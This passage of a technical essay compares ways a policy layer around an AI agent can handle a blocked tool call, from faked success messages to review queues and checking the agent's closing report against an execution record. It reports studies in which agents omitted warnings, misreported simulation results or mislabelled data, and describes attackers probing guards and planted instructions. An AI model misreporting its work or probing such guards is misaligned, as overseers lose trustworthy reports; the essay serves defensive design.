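| AgentHarm | 22.8 → 3.4 | 70.9% → 52.8% |

Zheng and colleagues did not test a version that revealed the reasoning, so these figures don't show how much the secrecy contributed. LeanGuard's results suggest that withholding the reason makes agents retry more. Agents doing ordinary work made about 1.6 attempts per blocked action without a reason and 1.4 with one. The extra attempts could make an attacker's probing harder to spot.

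It also makes the guard's mistakes harder to correct. In tests on recorded cases, StepGuard wrongly flagged 307 safe cases, 44% of which were harmless uses of sensitive tools. A manager who reads only "blocked by policy" can't recognise such a mistake. But StepGuard writes a short analysis of each call, which an operator could show to the manager while giving the agent only the denial.

### Sending it elsewhere and saying so

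With disclosed rewriting, the result might read "Policy: not sent to the auditor. Sent to compliance instead." Without the first sentence, an agent might assume that compliance had received an extra copy. The manager learns where the report went, but an attacker would also learn that the company diverts such emails, and possibly the address it uses.

Because of the redirected email, compliance now has customer records that the manager never asked anyone to send there. Disclosing the redirect makes the report true, but it doesn't mean the manager wanted the email to go to compliance.

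LeanGuard includes a test for this, as part of a search for an acceptable replacement when it denies a call. If x is the original set of arguments and C a list of possible edits, the search looks for an x′ in C such that

EditOK(x, x′) and D(x′) = allow

where EditOK means that the edit preserves what the user intended, and D is the policy's decision. An email to compliance satisfies the second condition but fails the first. The manager wanted the auditor to have the report, so no change of recipient can repair the call.

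Sankar and colleagues ran this search on recorded denials and did not show the results to any agent. It found a permitted edit for 88 of the 252 denials caused by an argument's value. In 64 of these cases, the edit sent a refund to the original payment method. If a layer made that change silently, the agent would wrongly tell a customer who had asked for the money on a gift card to expect it there.

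The layer could instead deny the call and suggest the edit. The agent would check with the customer and then make the new call itself, so the transcript would contain the call that ran. The Antigravity CLI user described earlier arrived at much the same arrangement.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that start jobs on supercomputers. Its gate allows or refuses each command but never edits it. A refusal can be as specific as "64 ranks exceeds maxRanks 1", where a rank is one of a job's parallel processes. That message could help an honest agent correct its request, but it would also show an attacker the exact limit. In five runs with 16 agents each, the gate refused all 24 launches prompted by planted instructions and allowed all 108 others.

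Disclosed rewriting also depends on the agent passing the note on to the user, and agents in Dip and colleagues' study often left out a warning they had received.

### Holding the email for review

The layer can store the email and return "Held for review. Not sent." The manager learns that the auditor is still waiting and can ask compliance to hurry. An attacker learns that a person will look at the message, and might either give up or send so many requests that the reviewers stop reading them carefully.

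When no one is available to approve a call, AGATE denies it and keeps the request for the operator to review. If the operator approves, AGATE issues a permission tied to the session, the tool and the exact arguments. Similarly, it saves changes to protected memory files as drafts that become final only after a review.

Such a permission can be too narrow to use. AGATE's approvals expire after 30 minutes by default. If the agent has finished by then, or has since rebuilt the report with new figures, the permission no longer covers the email. It would be simpler for the layer to send the stored email itself once compliance approves it.

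The agent's report also becomes outdated. "The email is waiting for review" may be true on Monday and false by Wednesday, after the agent has stopped. RFC 5321 addresses the same problem by requiring a server to report any failure that occurs after it accepts a message. A layer that holds an email should likewise tell the manager whether compliance released or rejected it, and set a deadline so that the email isn't held forever.

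Sometimes even the layer can't determine whether an action succeeded. LeanGuard reserves an action before running it and later records success, failure or "unknown". If the connection to the mail server breaks before the server confirms that it accepted an email, "unknown" is the only true status, and LeanGuard doesn't retry the action automatically. For the auditor's email, a retry could deliver the report twice.

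If nobody ever reads the review queue, "held for review" is another faked result, even though it correctly shows that the email has not been sent. Tired reviewers are also a risk. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people refused fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had already handled.

### Telling the user but not the agent

Another option is to tell only the manager about the block. The layer drops the email and falsely tells the agent that it was sent, but sends the manager a separate notice: "Policy blocked the email to the auditor because the agent had read customer records." The agent then reports that it sent the email, and the manager has to know that the notice is right and the agent is wrong. The notice should therefore arrive before the agent's report or with it.

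The secret may not last long. A natural reply to the agent is "The system blocked your email, so take out the customer records and try again." That reply becomes part of the transcript, and the agent now knows about the block:

send(auditor)ᵢ ; sentₒ ; "the system blocked your email"

The first two events look exactly like those of a permitted email, but the manager's message reveals the intervention. To hide it, the manager would have to pretend the email had been sent. Few people could keep that up for a whole working day, especially while asking the agent to help fix the problem.

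A short period of secrecy can still be useful, for example while security staff cancel a stolen key. But during that time, the agent keeps working from a false history. It might mark the audit request as complete in another system or tell a second agent that the auditor has the report. Notifying the manager doesn't correct either error.

The design fails if nobody reads the notice. An agent that runs overnight may pass its report to other software, which acts on "sent" before the manager wakes up. If no person is available, the layer should openly deny or hold the email so that the next program receives a true status.

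*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to involve a person without misleading the agent. Its guardrails first return a correction to the agent and let it try again. After a set number of failed attempts, they block the call permanently and alert a person, who receives the full history and all earlier feedback. The guardrails check for mistakes such as missing arguments, not for policy violations. In tests, they corrected 19.9% of failures with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

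A detailed notice is also a bad idea when the user is the suspect. AGATE considers an employee who deliberately gives an agent a harmful task while the employer controls the policy. If the finance manager were trying to leak customer records, a detailed notice would reveal which rule to get around. The layer could instead tell both the manager and the agent only "blocked by policy" and send the details to security staff. The manager would then get a true report that doesn't help much with a second attempt.

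If even the block must stay secret from the manager, no design can also give the manager a true report. This case is the closest parallel to the exception for hostile mail, and it should require the same very high confidence. The exception makes no sense for someone who runs an agent on their own computer under their own policy, because they are both the user and the operator.

### Checking the report against the execution record

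All the open designs above rely on the agent to tell the user what it has learned, and Xu and colleagues' tests showed that some agents don't. A layer that checks only tool calls can't prevent this, because the agent's closing message is not a tool call. LeanGuard has the same limit. In customer-service and travel tasks, attacks whose harm lay in the text of the reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

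The operator's software could instead build the report from the execution record, or check the agent's draft against it. One simple check would accept the claim "I did a" only if the record contains an entry in which

call that ran = a and outcome = success

For claims about data, the check would also compare what the tool returned with what the agent saw. Applied to the auditor example, it would correct all three variants:

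| Variant | Agent's draft | Execution record | Corrected report |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Recipient changed | "I've emailed the auditor" | An email to compliance, none to the auditor | "Not sent to the auditor. Policy redirected it to compliance." |
| (b) Email dropped | "I've emailed the auditor" | No email call ran | "Not sent. Policy blocked the email." |
| (c) Rows removed | "The report covers all 310 sales" | 350 rows returned, 310 shown | "Sent, but 40 of 350 sales are missing." |

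If the manager may not know how many rows are missing, the last report could say only that policy withheld some sales.

Software can apply the check easily if the agent attaches a tool call's identifier to each claim. Ordinary prose is harder to check because "The auditor is all set" may or may not mean that an email went out, and a language model that interprets such sentences can make mistakes. A safer layout would put a list of actions, generated from the record, above the agent's summary.

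AGATE keeps the kind of record this needs. It stores its decisions and the reasons for them outside the model, alongside the agent's actions, in a log that it can only add to. It also separates predicted effects from observed outcomes. The difference matters for the email because AGATE uses up a permission before the tool runs, so a used permission doesn't prove that anything was sent. Even a genuine "sent" from the mail server means only that the server accepted the message, and a failure notice could follow.

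Zhang and colleagues tested the log by rebuilding the history of 63 scenarios on two platforms, and the rebuilt version matched the live one every time. This shows that the log is internally consistent, but not that it is complete. For the 53 scenarios with a known sequence of steps, the log contained 334 of 376 expected steps on one platform and 328 on the other. In an earlier test, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, and the log did not record it. An action that bypasses AGATE may leave no trace.

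So if the log has no entry for an email, the email may still have gone out by another route. The corrected report for variant (b) is justified only if every route to the mail server passes through the layer. Otherwise, the report should say that there is no record of the email being sent.

A record of actions also can't show that the agent has reported a number correctly. In Metere's tests, 16 agents running a small model called Gemma 4 each had to simulate a fluid at a given temperature and report its average pressure. In the most successful run, 15 used the right temperature, but only ten reported a result and only five came within 1% of the figure in their own log. One reported 2,606 when the log gave 1.395, because it had added the values instead of averaging them. In a run with a different prompt, 12 of the 16 used the default settings but labelled the results with their assigned temperatures.

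None of these errors broke the policy, and every wrong report had the expected format. Only a separate calculation from the logs revealed the errors. Metere therefore advises anyone who relies on such results to always recompute them from the simulation's output instead of trusting the agent's report. The recomputation should run under an account that the agent can't use, because otherwise the agent could change its input files.

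In variant (c), the recalculation has to start from the 350 rows that the database returned, not the 310 that the agent received.

The record can also reveal more than a denial would, because it contains the rule, the original arguments and perhaps the customer data. AGATE masks sensitive fields for this reason. If the software sends a wrong draft back to the agent for correction, the agent learns about the block, and an attacker may too. If the software corrects the report only on the manager's screen, the agent's transcript keeps the false version, and the manager may again reveal the secret in a reply.

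### Combining the designs

An operator can combine these designs. For the auditor's email, the layer could return "Held for review. Not sent." to the agent and send the rule and the reason to the manager. The software could then check the agent's closing message against the record. An attacker who controls the agent would learn only that the email was waiting, unless the manager mentioned the reason in the conversation. The company would need a reviewer for the queue and a record that covers every way of sending email.

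The table compares the designs by the three aims of concealment: discouraging another attempt, keeping decoys believable and preventing leaks through denials. Decoys conflict with a true report less than the table may suggest. APEX puts them only in text that the task doesn't need, so the manager's report never depends on one. A decoy has also usually served its purpose by the time it triggers a denial.

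| Design | Discourages another attempt | Keeps a decoy believable | Prevents leaks through denials | Gives the user a true report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked "sent", for comparison | Yes, until the attacker notices that nothing arrived | Yes | Yes, if all later answers are consistent | No |
| Denial with a reason | No, unless the layer limits attempts | Until the agent uses it | No, it reveals the rule | Yes, if the agent passes it on |
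| Denial without a reason | Partly | Until the agent uses it | Mostly, though repeated attempts can reveal the rule | Yes, but without an explanation, if the agent passes it on |
| Disclosed rewriting | No, unless the layer limits attempts | Until the agent uses it | No, it reveals what the layer changed | Yes, if the agent passes it on |
| Held for review | Partly, because a person will look | Until the agent uses it | Mostly, if the status gives no reason | Yes, if someone reviews it and reports the decision |
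| False "sent" to the agent, notice to the user | Until the user mentions the block | Until the user mentions the block | Until the user mentions the block | Yes, if the user reads the notice and is not the suspect |
| Report checked against the execution record | Depends on what the agent receives | Depends on what the agent receives | Depends on what the agent receives | Yes, for everything the record covers |
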